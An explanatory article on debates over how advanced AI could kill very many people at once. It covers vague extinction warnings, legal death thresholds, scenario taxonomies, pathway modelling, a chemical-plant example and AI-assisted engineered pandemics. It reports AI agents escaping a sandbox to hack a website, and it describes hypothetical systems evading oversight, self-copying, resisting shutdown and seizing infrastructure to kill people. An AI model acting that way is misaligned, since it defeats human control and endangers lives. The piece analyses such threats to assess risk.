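# How Advanced AI Could Cause Mass Death in a Single Event: Specific Scenarios and General Warnings

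## General warnings and specific scenarios

Researchers, AI company executives and legislators have argued for several years that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people at once. They most often name an engineered pandemic, a nuclear or automated war, an attack on power, water or hospitals, and a sudden killing by an AI system that people can no longer stop. Some also describe step by step how the deaths would happen, but many do not, and much of the public argument about AI and mass death has been about that omission.

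The argument reached a large audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why in a thread on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. He wrote that both companies were acting irresponsibly by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Such an AI would far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task and would make itself more capable. Coxon also wrote, in posts that Zeteo collected in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and that this could happen before the end of the decade.

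Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within 90 minutes that Coxon was correct. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning getting it to pursue what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Other current and former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own statements, though not all made the same claim. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability for literal extinction, only that AI could go badly for humanity in a number of ways.

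Within two days Coxon's first post had more than 150 million views, and journalists had begun to object to it. In a Fortune commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complained that the post was vague and offered no proof or specific examples. Coxon had pointed to no project that anyone could shut down, shared no emails or screenshots, and proposed no legislation. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* said that members of Congress needed to hear the warnings, but also called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

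Forlini and Lorenz mostly wanted evidence of how the companies had behaved. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, wanted an explanation of how AI would kill everyone, so a leaked email might satisfy Forlini without answering his objection. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) credited Coxon with useful testimony about what people inside the companies think, and took Hubinger's reply as corroboration. But he argued that even if machines wanted to take over, were superintelligent, and could not simply be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence lead to the death of the whole species. He had never seen anyone in Coxon's camp do that well.

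Coxon largely conceded Marcus's point. Later that month, he wrote that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, and added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios" (Associated Press, in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, 2026). Whether that difficulty counts against the warning is a separate dispute.

### Warnings, scenarios and threat models

A general warning, such as Coxon's post, claims that AI could cause a catastrophe but doesn't describe the steps that would lead to it. A scenario describes a catastrophe as a sequence of steps, each of which someone could check or deny. The causal pathway is the chain of steps from a starting condition to the deaths. A barrier is anything that can stop the chain at one of its steps, such as a safeguard, a physical limit or a public response.

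An example makes the difference easier to see. The mathematicians Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman had already tried to answer the question "But how?", which they describe as ever-present in debates on AI policy, more than a year before Coxon resigned. One of the stories that Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell runs as follows:

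- Automation makes countries more self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose from a war.
- Armies replace soldiers with drones, and then hand command of the drone fleets to AI systems because no human can direct millions of machines at once.
- Leaders who want to look tough write their "red lines" directly into the fleets' instructions.
- One violation sets off an automatic counterattack, which crosses another red line, and so on.
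- Leaders who try to halt the exchange find it hard to do and look weak for trying. The war spreads until almost everyone is dead.

A reader can attack this at any link. Perhaps governments would never give up the ability to recall their drones, or perhaps a drone war would burn out long before it reached most of the world's population. Coxon's sentence gives a critic no such handle; one can only believe or disbelieve it whole. That doesn't make the story about drones more likely to come true. It has more ways to be wrong, and its advantage is that people can find out which of them apply. (What a scenario must contain before it deserves to be taken seriously is a further matter.)

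The September warnings did include some steps. Coxon told CNN that he was less afraid of what models could do now than of AI being used to "make itself more intelligent". Axios outlined a similar sequence, in which the technology keeps improving faster than its makers expected, will soon be able to improve itself, and then becomes much harder to predict or control. These warnings include the first steps and the final outcome, everybody's death, but not the steps between them.

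*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), published by Axios the day after Coxon's thread, divides the danger into two broad paths. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Such a system might evade oversight, copy itself and resist shutdown. It might then develop weapons, cripple infrastructure with a cyberattack, or concentrate power until civilization collapsed. This is more detail than Coxon offered, but it is still closer to a list of routes than to a scenario, because Scribner doesn't explain how any of these acts would kill everyone or what obstacles they would face.

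Forlini and her editor thought that Coxon's post spread so far partly because of recent news that AI agents belonging to OpenAI had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident made the first step of the loss-of-control path, a system escaping its confinement, easier to imagine. It is evidence for that step but not for any later step between the escape and mass death.

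AI companies have their own name for the worked-out version. A threat model is a developer's or analyst's statement of who or what could cause a harm, with which capabilities and by which steps. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, a capability joins the list of those that OpenAI tracks most closely only if it meets five criteria:

- It must be possible to identify a causal pathway to severe harm.
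- Tests must exist, or OpenAI must be able to build them, that measure the capability behind the harm.
- There must be a plausible threat model in which the harm is severe.
- The harm must be new, in that nobody could bring it about in the same way with the tools of 2021 or so.
- The harm must be immediate, or else impossible to remedy.

Capabilities that fall short go on a second list for further research. In April 2025, that list included nuclear and radiological weapons and the ability of a system to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown on its own.

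The pathways for the capabilities that passed also differ greatly in how far they go. For biology, OpenAI describes a model enabling an expert to create a dangerous new threat, with a result that "could cause millions of deaths". For AI self-improvement, the capability that Coxon fears, OpenAI describes faster research leading to new risks that outpace the company's oversight, and then to risks to human control of the system, but it doesn't mention deaths. Elsewhere it candidly describes the consequences as "hard-to-predict", which puts its account of self-improvement in roughly the same position as Coxon's. The gap that journalists found in a post on X also appears in a formal policy document.

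In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of scientists and other AI figures, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a "global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Geudens, 2026, *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*). The statement gives no date, probability or mechanism. It uses pandemics and nuclear war to convey the size of the risk, although people now also name both among the ways AI could kill.

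The posts of September 2026 are more precise than that statement on timing and likelihood. Coxon gave a date, the end of the decade, and Hubinger gave a probability and a period. Neither man added a step to the pathway, so their warnings are just as general about how the catastrophe would happen. A figure like Hubinger's is called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Scribner notes that people who quote one may mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

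### How many deaths count as mass death

People who discuss catastrophe from AI use the same few words for events of wildly different size. The smallest threshold is in American state law. California's governor signed the first of these laws on 29 September 2025. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will make a material contribution to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

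- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois now use the same threshold, but older reports about California and New York give a higher one. An earlier draft of SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people. When New York's bill was still under debate, TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that it used a different term, "critical harm", and a threshold of 100 or more people killed or seriously injured. New York then amended the law to bring it closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes.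 The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the threshold at "more than fifty people" in a single incident.

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches California's definition on the number of people, the sum of money, the single incident and the three kinds of conduct. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions virtually identical. The Illinois law and New York's amended act both take effect on 1 January 2027.

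An incident could meet the statutory definition without killing anyone, because serious injuries and property damage also count. Summaries tend to omit the injuries. The California committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, gives the threshold as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its legal duties, likewise refers to more than 50 fatalities.

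OpenAI's own threshold is much higher. Under its Preparedness Framework, a harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get proportionate attention. It therefore uses two thresholds, and acknowledges in the newer document that its definitions may differ. An incident that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under the first threshold but would fall below severe harm under the second.

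Most people probably have higher numbers in mind when they hear about AI and mass death. Research on global catastrophes commonly uses a cut-off of several million deaths. Critch and Tsimerman write about omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. Extinction is a still stronger claim, since it means the death of every human.

| Size of the event | Who uses it |
|---|---|
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident | "Catastrophic risk" in the laws of California, New York and Illinois |
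| Thousands killed or gravely injured | "Severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework of OpenAI |
| Several million killed | A common cut-off in research on global catastrophes |
| Most of humanity killed | The lower end of omnicide, as Critch and Tsimerman use the word in their stories |
| Everyone killed | Extinction: the 2023 statement, and the posts by Coxon and Hubinger |

The number of deaths in the bottom row is more than 150 million times the number in the top row. Evidence for one row provides little support for the rows below it. A convincing demonstration that a model could help somebody kill 60 people would matter a great deal to a California regulator but would be almost irrelevant to Hubinger's 10% estimate. Likewise, finding extinction far-fetched is no reason to doubt that AI could contribute to thousands of deaths.

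### What makes an event single and sudden

A single event is one connected incident whose deaths come from one cause within a short time. Gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, does not fit this definition because humanity slowly loses control over politics, the economy and culture without any single identifiable incident.

The state laws address this with the words "single incident". If a model contributed to 60 deaths on 60 unconnected occasions, the total would pass 50, but on a plain reading no single incident would. However, the California Legislature did not define "incident" separately or limit how long one may last, which leaves some room for argument about cases such as a string of linked cyberattacks over several weeks.

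OpenAI's criterion is instead about speed and reversibility. The harm must be felt immediately, or be inevitable once it has begun because no feasible measure could remedy it. The second alternative matters for pandemics, which can take months to kill their victims. If one release started a pandemic and nobody could contain it afterwards, then everything that decided the outcome happened near the beginning. It makes sense to treat that as a single event, though "a short time" then has to mean anything from minutes to many months.

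Critch and Tsimerman focus on killing and leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, because events in which people are killed are more abrupt and "thus arguably more time-sensitive to avert". A slow decline leaves people time to notice it, though by then they may not be able to do anything about it.

### Sorting scenarios by who intends to kill

Scenarios can also differ in who, if anyone, means for people to die. Critch and Tsimerman sort omnicides by that question alone. They ask first whether an intent to kill lies behind the event, and if one does, they ask who holds it. That produces five classes, each with a story to illustrate it:

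- No one intends to kill. Robots and AI systems take over the work, then most of the consumption, then politics. Machines pay better than crops, so solar panels and other infrastructure replace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve.
- A state intends to kill. The story of the drone fleets and their red lines belongs here.
- An institution intends to kill. Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases a pathogen while holding back a vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails.
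- Individuals intend to kill. A small group that wants humanity gone plans an attack with the help of AI.
- An AI system itself intends to kill. Two AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, and win a war with the help of the humans who side with them. They later build an economy that needs no people and kill the survivors.

Every omnicide falls into at least one class, since there either is an intent to kill or there isn't, and some fall into several. For example, a government might order a limited strike, which an AI system with murderous aims of its own then widens until almost nobody is left. Both the state and the AI intended to kill. The scheme assigns such cases to the first class that fits, in the order no intent, states, institutions, individuals, AI, so this one counts as an omnicide by a state. The AI class therefore contains only events in which no human intended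 to kill, and a count of scenarios would find fewer in it than a looser reading would give.

The word "intentional" also covers cases in which nobody wants humanity dead, such as the drone scenario. Critch and Tsimerman call that scenario intentional because the states meant to kill some people and the rest died as a result. They compare this with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a killer who means to hit one person is also responsible for the others he hits. Without this rule, most wars that escalated out of control would be classed as unintentional.

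The scheme covers cases that simpler divisions miss. Scribner's two paths, misuse and loss of control, have no obvious place for the story in which people starve because farming no longer pays, since people lose control in it without a rogue system taking it from them. All three state laws exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so an automated war that grew out of lawful American military action could kill millions and still not be a "catastrophic risk" in California. But sorting by intent leaves open how people die. A pathogen kills people in the story about robotics companies, but a state, a small group or an AI system could also release one, and each would face much the same barriers in the laboratory.

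The five stories are uneven as scenarios. The unintentional one unfolds over several years, from chatbots answering business letters in 2026 to famine some time after 2030. It is closer to gradual disempowerment than to a single event, even though Critch and Tsimerman say they chose their subject because killing is abrupt. Several stories give dates for their early steps, such as humanoid robots becoming commonplace from 2027, which makes those steps easy to check. The later steps, in which people die, tend to be less detailed. In the story about individuals, the attackers rehearse in a simulated world until they have worked out every problem, then launch the plan, and most or all humans die. Critch and Tsimerman acknowledge that such a plan could normally fail at many steps, but they use the rehearsal to remove all of these risks in one sentence and never describe what the attackers do.

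## The parts of a worked-out scenario

A story about mass death can have dates, characters and a convincing opening but leave out the steps between that opening and the deaths. The story about attackers who rehearse in a simulated world until nothing can go wrong has this gap. Safety engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power look for such gaps by writing down each step by which a hazard leads to harm. A few researchers have tried to do the same for AI, and regulators and AI companies now use versions of the method.

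### From hazard to harm

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that prominent people warn of extinction from AI in vague terms, and that hardly anyone describes the steps from today's systems to a catastrophe. To describe those steps, Chin uses three terms from risk management: a hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is a change in circumstances, and a consequence is what the event leads to. For each of six commonly discussed risks, Chin identifies all three and draws a flow chart of one example.

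| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model with the relevant capabilities | Someone releases an agent | Mass injury and loss of life |
| Cyber offence | A model with offensive cyber capabilities | Someone carries out an attack | Damaged infrastructure, disrupted supply chains, more international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
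| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental risk | Data centres that use a lot of energy | Use of carbon-intensive energy rises | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical risk | An unstable international situation | Any event could be the trigger | Conflict and war |

The rows differ a lot in how much they explain. In the first, the link between the model and the deaths is fairly clear. The third gives very few steps between superintelligence and extinction. Chin took that pathway from a work of fiction, concedes that some readers may find it unrealistic, and observes that arguments about sudden loss of control typically don't spell out the physical steps. The people who make those arguments mostly want to stop superintelligence from being built or to align it first, so they spend less effort on what it would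 do afterwards. In the last row, the event is unspecified because anything might set off the war.

Drawing the pathway also helps show where people could intervene. For a biological attack, some of the measures Chin lists reduce what the model can do, and others come later and make a pandemic less likely or less severe. For sudden loss of control, nearly all the measures come before the superintelligence exists. Chin covers only one scenario per risk and assigns no probabilities, so the charts show that someone can describe a pathway, but not that it is likely.

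*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) focuses on the links between the steps of a scenario. Its illustrative chain runs from a hazardous use or behaviour of AI to real-world effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention, a catastrophe for civilization, failed preservation or recovery, and finally extinction or another permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki write that "each arrow requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument". A model's excellent score on a reasoning test might support the first arrow, but it would not show whether an outbreak would spread or whether survivors would recover.

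Sienicki and Sienicki call their approach failure-mode analysis, but they point out that it isn't the standard engineering procedure of that name. They don't score how often each failure occurs or how easy it is to detect. A critic can use the approach to find a missing argument, but it gives no rule for how strong that argument has to be. They also warn that breaking one link lowers the risk from that pathway but may leave other pathways to the same outcome open.

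### Seven parts

A worked-out scenario has seven parts: who or what starts it, the AI capability it requires, access to the physical world, the cause of death, how that cause reaches many people, why defences and responses fail, and the end state.

A worked-out scenario starts with an actor and, if there is one, an intention. The actor could be a state, a company, a small group or an AI system, and in an accident nobody intends harm. The actor's skill also matters, because a novice and an expert need very different help. OpenAI sets its lower threshold for biology, called High, at a model that helps people with basic technical training create known threats. A model can reach the upper threshold, Critical, by enabling an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. "Terrorists could use AI" describes both cases. Vague accounts tend to name "bad actors" or simply "AI" and never describe them further.

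A complete account of the AI's capability includes a task specific enough to test and how well current models do it. Writers usually offer an adjective instead. If a writer calls the system "superintelligent" and treats that as the reason every later step succeeds, the writer hasn't explained how those steps would happen.

Another substitute is a trend. Axios's outline of the September warnings, for instance, relies on the idea that AI is improving faster than people's ability to control it. Sienicki and Sienicki write this as a gap:

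G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) is the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap G increases. But neither quantity has an agreed scale, so a widening gap may still leave people with enough control, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. The trend is a fair reason to worry, but it doesn't show what an AI system must be able to do at each step.

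The third part is how the AI affects the physical world, since software alone can't poison or starve anyone. A person might follow a model's advice, a machine might carry out its commands, or an official might let it make a decision. Descriptions of scenarios often skip this step. "Builds drones", for example, leaves out the factories, materials, money and permission required. Chin notes that a cyberattack can take place entirely in the digital domain, so an AI system could in theory carry it out alone. This also makes the harm less direct, because the harm depends on what the attack hits.

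A scenario should give a cause of death that a doctor could put on a death certificate, such as infection, burns, poisoning, starvation or cold. Writers who haven't chosen one write "collapse" or "disruption" instead. Scribner's remark that an AI system might cripple infrastructure doesn't give one either. When infrastructure fails, people die from lack of what it supplied, and some people can get that elsewhere.

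A cause of death that works on one person may still not reach many. Chin uses as a precedent one of the worst biological attacks in history, in which somebody sent a biological agent through the American post in 2001. According to the investigators, the perpetrator had the necessary knowledge and highly sophisticated laboratory equipment. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The first four parts of the scenario were all in place without any help from modern AI, but the attack fell far short of mass death. The fifth part therefore needs a mechanism of spread, such as contagion, a large number of weapons or a system that many people depend on, and some estimate of how many people it exposes. A sudden jump in the number of people affected from one sentence to the next is a sign that the mechanism is missing.

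Most stories say too little about defences and responses. The author has to list the barriers that a reasonable opponent would raise and explain why each would fail. These include barriers that operate before the harm starts, such as a developer's safeguards, and the later reactions of doctors, soldiers or ordinary people. An author who claims that the harm happens "before anyone can respond" has to argue for how long both the harm and a response would take. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone describing extinction must also explain why biological survival and adaptation fail, given that people live all over the world in very different circumstances.

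The seventh part is the end state, which covers how many people are dead, over what period, and what the survivors can still do. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three extreme endpoints. Extinction means that every human is dead. In irreversible civilizational collapse, some people may survive, but humanity has permanently lost the capacity for a viable future. In permanent disempowerment, people have lost their influence over humanity's future and any realistic way to regain it, though they may live in comfort. The terms "doom" and "existential catastrophe" don't distinguish among the three. A disaster that killed ten million people but left the rest of the world able to recover would still be a mass death scenario, though it would meet none of these definitions.

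### How developers judge a pathway

European regulation now requires some of this work. The EU AI Act places obligations on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risks, and these companies can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must model how each systemic risk could come about. The Code, which Chin quotes, defines this as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" from a model to the risk. The Code covers four risks: cyber offence, weapons of the kind in Chin's first row, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It uses the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin prefers the term because "threat" suggests an attacker, and some AI risks don't have one.

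The duty doesn't guarantee that the public sees the result. OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of the four risks and is still in the early stages of doing so for the fourth, harmful manipulation. But the tiers it publishes describe what a model can do, such as whether it gives meaningful help to a novice, and include no estimate of how many people would die.

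OpenAI's five criteria (plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable) are less demanding than they may sound. A harm can count as plausible even if no one has shown that the pathway to it is likely. "Measurable" refers to the capability, not the harm. An old kind of harm can qualify as net new if AI puts it within reach of a new kind of actor, makes it cheaper to cause or increases its scale. The fixed comparison with the tools of 2021 matters because a company that compared each model only with the previous one could find a small difference every time while the total kept growing.

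Meta's framework partly informed those criteria. In the first version, Meta (2025) began with the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent and worked backwards to the pathways that could produce them. A threat scenario, in its usage, describes an essential part of such a pathway. Meta then asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" that part:

- If the model would not provide significant uplift, meaning help beyond what people could get from other available means, Meta could release it.
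- If it would provide significant uplift without enabling the whole scenario, Meta would hold back release until safeguards had lowered the risk.
- If it would uniquely enable the scenario, Meta would pause development and investigate whether other barriers to the catastrophe remained. Any that it found would become new threat scenarios to test.

The third step is a good feature because Meta doesn't assume that a model which gets past one barrier has got past them all. But the test has two problems. First, Meta reasoned that if a model couldn't uniquely enable the scenario, nobody could use it to bring about the catastrophe, because an essential part of the pathway would still be a barrier. That holds only if there is no way round that part. Elsewhere in the same document, Meta calls its threat scenarios "potentially sufficient" for the outcome, which means there may be other routes that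 the barrier doesn't block. Second, Meta set no fixed date for the comparison with existing tools. Once a rival company had released a model with the same ability, Meta's model would no longer be unique, even though the danger to the public would have grown.

Meta has since dropped the phrase. The second version of its policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, uses the test of whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. This test is easier to meet, because a model can contribute substantially to something people could also do without it. Meta has also added loss of control to its two earlier areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The framework refers to "threat scenarios involving human threat actors", which allows for scenarios without human actors.

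OpenAI's written criteria have changed less. Its Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, kept the 2025 Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The old thresholds were still in use in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. But a revision is coming. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) argued for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other dangerous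 industries. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and is working on a framework for it.

### How the companies scored

A study by SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, checked how much of this modelling appears in company policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) graded twelve companies on 65 criteria, from 0% for not mentioning a practice to 100% for an exemplary one. On risk modelling, Meta scored highest with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%, and the other ten scored between 4% and 29%. No company published severity or probability scores for its risk models or firmly committed to revising those models in light of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make an AI model do harm.

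Meta did well because it described its process and gave a scenario for each catastrophic outcome. xAI got credit for listing five concrete steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, the only published risk model that Stelling and colleagues found in any of the frameworks. Even the leading examples often have little to do with mass death. One of Meta's "catastrophic outcomes" is an automated break-in at a well-protected company for theft or ransom, and another is economic damage from large-scale fraud. As accounts of how people would die, both lack the fourth part and everything after it.

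The scores measure whether a practice appears in a document, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this approach. A company could score badly because it kept careful work private, or score well by describing a poor process in detail. Some omissions are deliberate. Meta withheld the full steps of its scenarios while it considered how to balance transparency against security. That is reasonable, but an outsider can't tell whether a company withheld a step or never worked it out. Some scores are also out of date. They cover the "uniquely enable" version of Meta's framework, and in February 2026, after the scoring ended, Anthropic replaced the policy that the evaluators had read.

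The evaluation also found that two developers treat unfinished scenarios differently. Cohere, a smaller developer that came last overall, excludes nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of AI systems that copy themselves, partly because, it says, studies of them often lack "clear theoretical threat models". OpenAI looked at much the same risks and also found the threat model for self-copying systems too immature, but it put these risks on its list for further research. OpenAI's response is better, because a missing pathway may mean either that none exists or that nobody has done the work to find one.

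### Five tests

Developers use criteria meant for sorting capabilities, but together with the work on pathways, these criteria also suggest five tests for any scenario of mass death.

1. Every step could be false. A reader should be able to say what evidence would count against it. "The AI finds a way" fails, since nothing could contradict it.
2. AI makes a difference that other tools would not. If the same people could do the same damage with a search engine and a textbook, the scenario is about those people. The author also has to say which tools the comparison includes, as the trouble with "uniquely enable" shows.
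3. The death toll follows from the stated cause. Someone who knows how many people are exposed and what share of them would die should arrive at roughly the number that the author claims.
4. Barriers are named, including the inconvenient ones. OpenAI does this for nuclear weapons, where it lists classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment among the obstacles that would remain even if a model were very capable.
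5. Early signs could be observed. Some step before the deaths should leave a trace that people can look for while there is still time to act.

A scenario can do very well on one test and badly on another. OpenAI gives unusually precise early signs of AI self-improvement: an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, and a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace sustained for several months. But its threat model for self-improvement includes no cause of death, so it can't be used to estimate a death toll.

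In 2025 OpenAI defined a level of hacking ability that would worry it, and in 2026 its Astra model reached that level. OpenAI found that Astra, with the right tools and access, can discover unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This early sign confirms the second part of some cyber scenarios, but it adds no evidence about the cause of death, the spread or the failure of defences.

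Passing all five tests doesn't make a scenario probable, and every extra step that has to go right can only lower its probability.

### A worked example

The warning "AI could cause a disaster at a chemical plant" could refer to an attack, sabotage by a system that has escaped control, or an accident, though it sounds more specific than "AI could kill us all" because it names a place. The table below develops the accident scenario in general terms.

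| Part | What the scenario contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what starts it | A company puts an AI agent in charge of a plant to save on staff. Nobody intends harm. | Nothing essential |
| AI capability | The agent runs the plant so well for months that people stop checking its work. It then misjudges a situation that it never met in training. | How often such an agent makes serious mistakes |
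| Physical access | The agent's commands reach the equipment without human approval. | Evidence that a company would allow this, and that regulators would let it |
| Cause of death | A toxic release poisons people. | The dose that people would receive |
| Reach | The release drifts over nearby homes. | The amount released, the number of people within range, and any route to people further away |
| Failure of defences | Empty | Why independent safety equipment, the remaining staff and the emergency services all fail |
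| End state | Deaths around one site. The plant closes, and the rest of the country carries on. | The number of deaths |

A safety engineer could probably fill in the amounts and the number of neighbours from a real plant's records, and a developer could measure the agent's error rate in a simulator. The sixth row is harder to fill in, because the agent's mistake explains how the release begins but not why equipment outside the agent's control would also fail. The original sentence doesn't include a reason, such as the company neglecting maintenance or putting the safety equipment under the agent's control too. Either assumption would add a step that an inspector could check.

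The scenario is also weak on the second test, because chemical plants had deadly accidents long before AI, and ordinary control software can fail too. AI makes a difference only if the company cut its staff because of the agent, or if the agent fails in ways that older software would not. On the third test, the toll can't exceed the number of people the release reaches. It could be terrible for a town and might well exceed the 50 people in California's law, but an accident at a single plant could not kill millions.

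A scenario with a higher death toll could involve hundreds of plants using the same model, which fails at all of them at once. Sienicki and Sienicki raise this kind of possibility, since failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models. But this would be a different scenario, with an additional causal step to justify. Plants differ in their equipment, stocks, staff and weather on the day, so the author would have to explain why the same mistake occurred at so many of them before the first accident led anyone to switch the agents off.

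If the accident were replaced with an attack, the first three rows would need rewriting, but the poison and the number of people within range would stay much the same. The sixth row would include an opponent who wants the defences to fail, but it would still need an explanation of how they fail.

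## Engineered pandemics

In the scenario that people in the AI industry cite most often, a person or small group wants to kill on a huge scale and, with help from an AI system, makes and releases a contagious pathogen that kills millions. RAND, a research organisation, outlined a version in 2025 in which humans also oversaw and carried out the attack, according to ABC News. If an AI system released a pathogen for its own reasons, that would be loss of control, which raises different questions.

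A contagious pathogen multiplies in each person it infects, so the number of deaths depends much less on how much the attacker made than it would in a toxic release. One small laboratory could therefore, in principle, cause millions of deaths.

### The stages of an attack

The table gives the stages in the order in which they would happen.

| Stage | What AI might change | What stands in the way |
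|---|---|---|
| Intent | An attack looks feasible to people who would otherwise have dismissed the idea | Very few people want to kill strangers in large numbers, and disease suits few of their motives |
| Knowledge | A model gathers scattered information, explains it and answers follow-up questions | Safeguards on the models, and a beginner's inability to spot a wrong answer |
| Laboratory work | A model coaches the user and helps to work out why something failed | Practical skill, equipment, screening of DNA orders, and months of effort |
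| Release | A model helps with planning and logistics | Police and intelligence services, and mistakes under real conditions |
| Spread | AI helps to identify or design a pathogen that spreads well | Nobody can be sure how a pathogen will behave outside the laboratory |
| Public response | An attack moves faster than the authorities expect | Detection, isolation, treatment and vaccines |

For *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) interviewed experts in virology, biosafety and national security about such barriers. Many said that no single technical step blocks every attacker, and that removing one step would not guarantee success. They compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese: each has holes, but the holes rarely line up. On this view, an AI system that helped a little at several stages could matter more than one that helped a lot at a single stage,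 because the effects multiply.

### Skill and motive

The best-known argument that AI makes such an attack more likely comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Large-scale destruction takes both ability and motive, which he thinks rarely occur in the same person. Somebody who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill people usually lacks the skill. AI could supply it, since "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

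Amodei worries less about a model reciting facts than about it guiding an ordinary person through a process lasting weeks or months, as technical support might, and helping whenever something goes wrong. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But across millions of potential users and several years, he sees a serious risk of a major attack, possibly with millions of deaths.

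Critics reply that the shortage of attackers has more to do with motive than with skill. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation on long-term risks, told Transformer (*How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*) that most people don't want to commit terrorism and are busy with other things. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedicine, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This is good evidence that skill doesn't produce motive, but much weaker evidence against Amodei, because he expects people with doctorates to be harmless. His argument depends on how many unskilled people would attack if they could, which the record so far can't show.

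Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument, which he says he rarely hears, is that violent people may have little motive to use a disease as a weapon. It might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. It also takes months of laboratory work, and most of them lack the patience. He still calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change, organised terrorists can be very patient, and motive and patience only have to coincide once.

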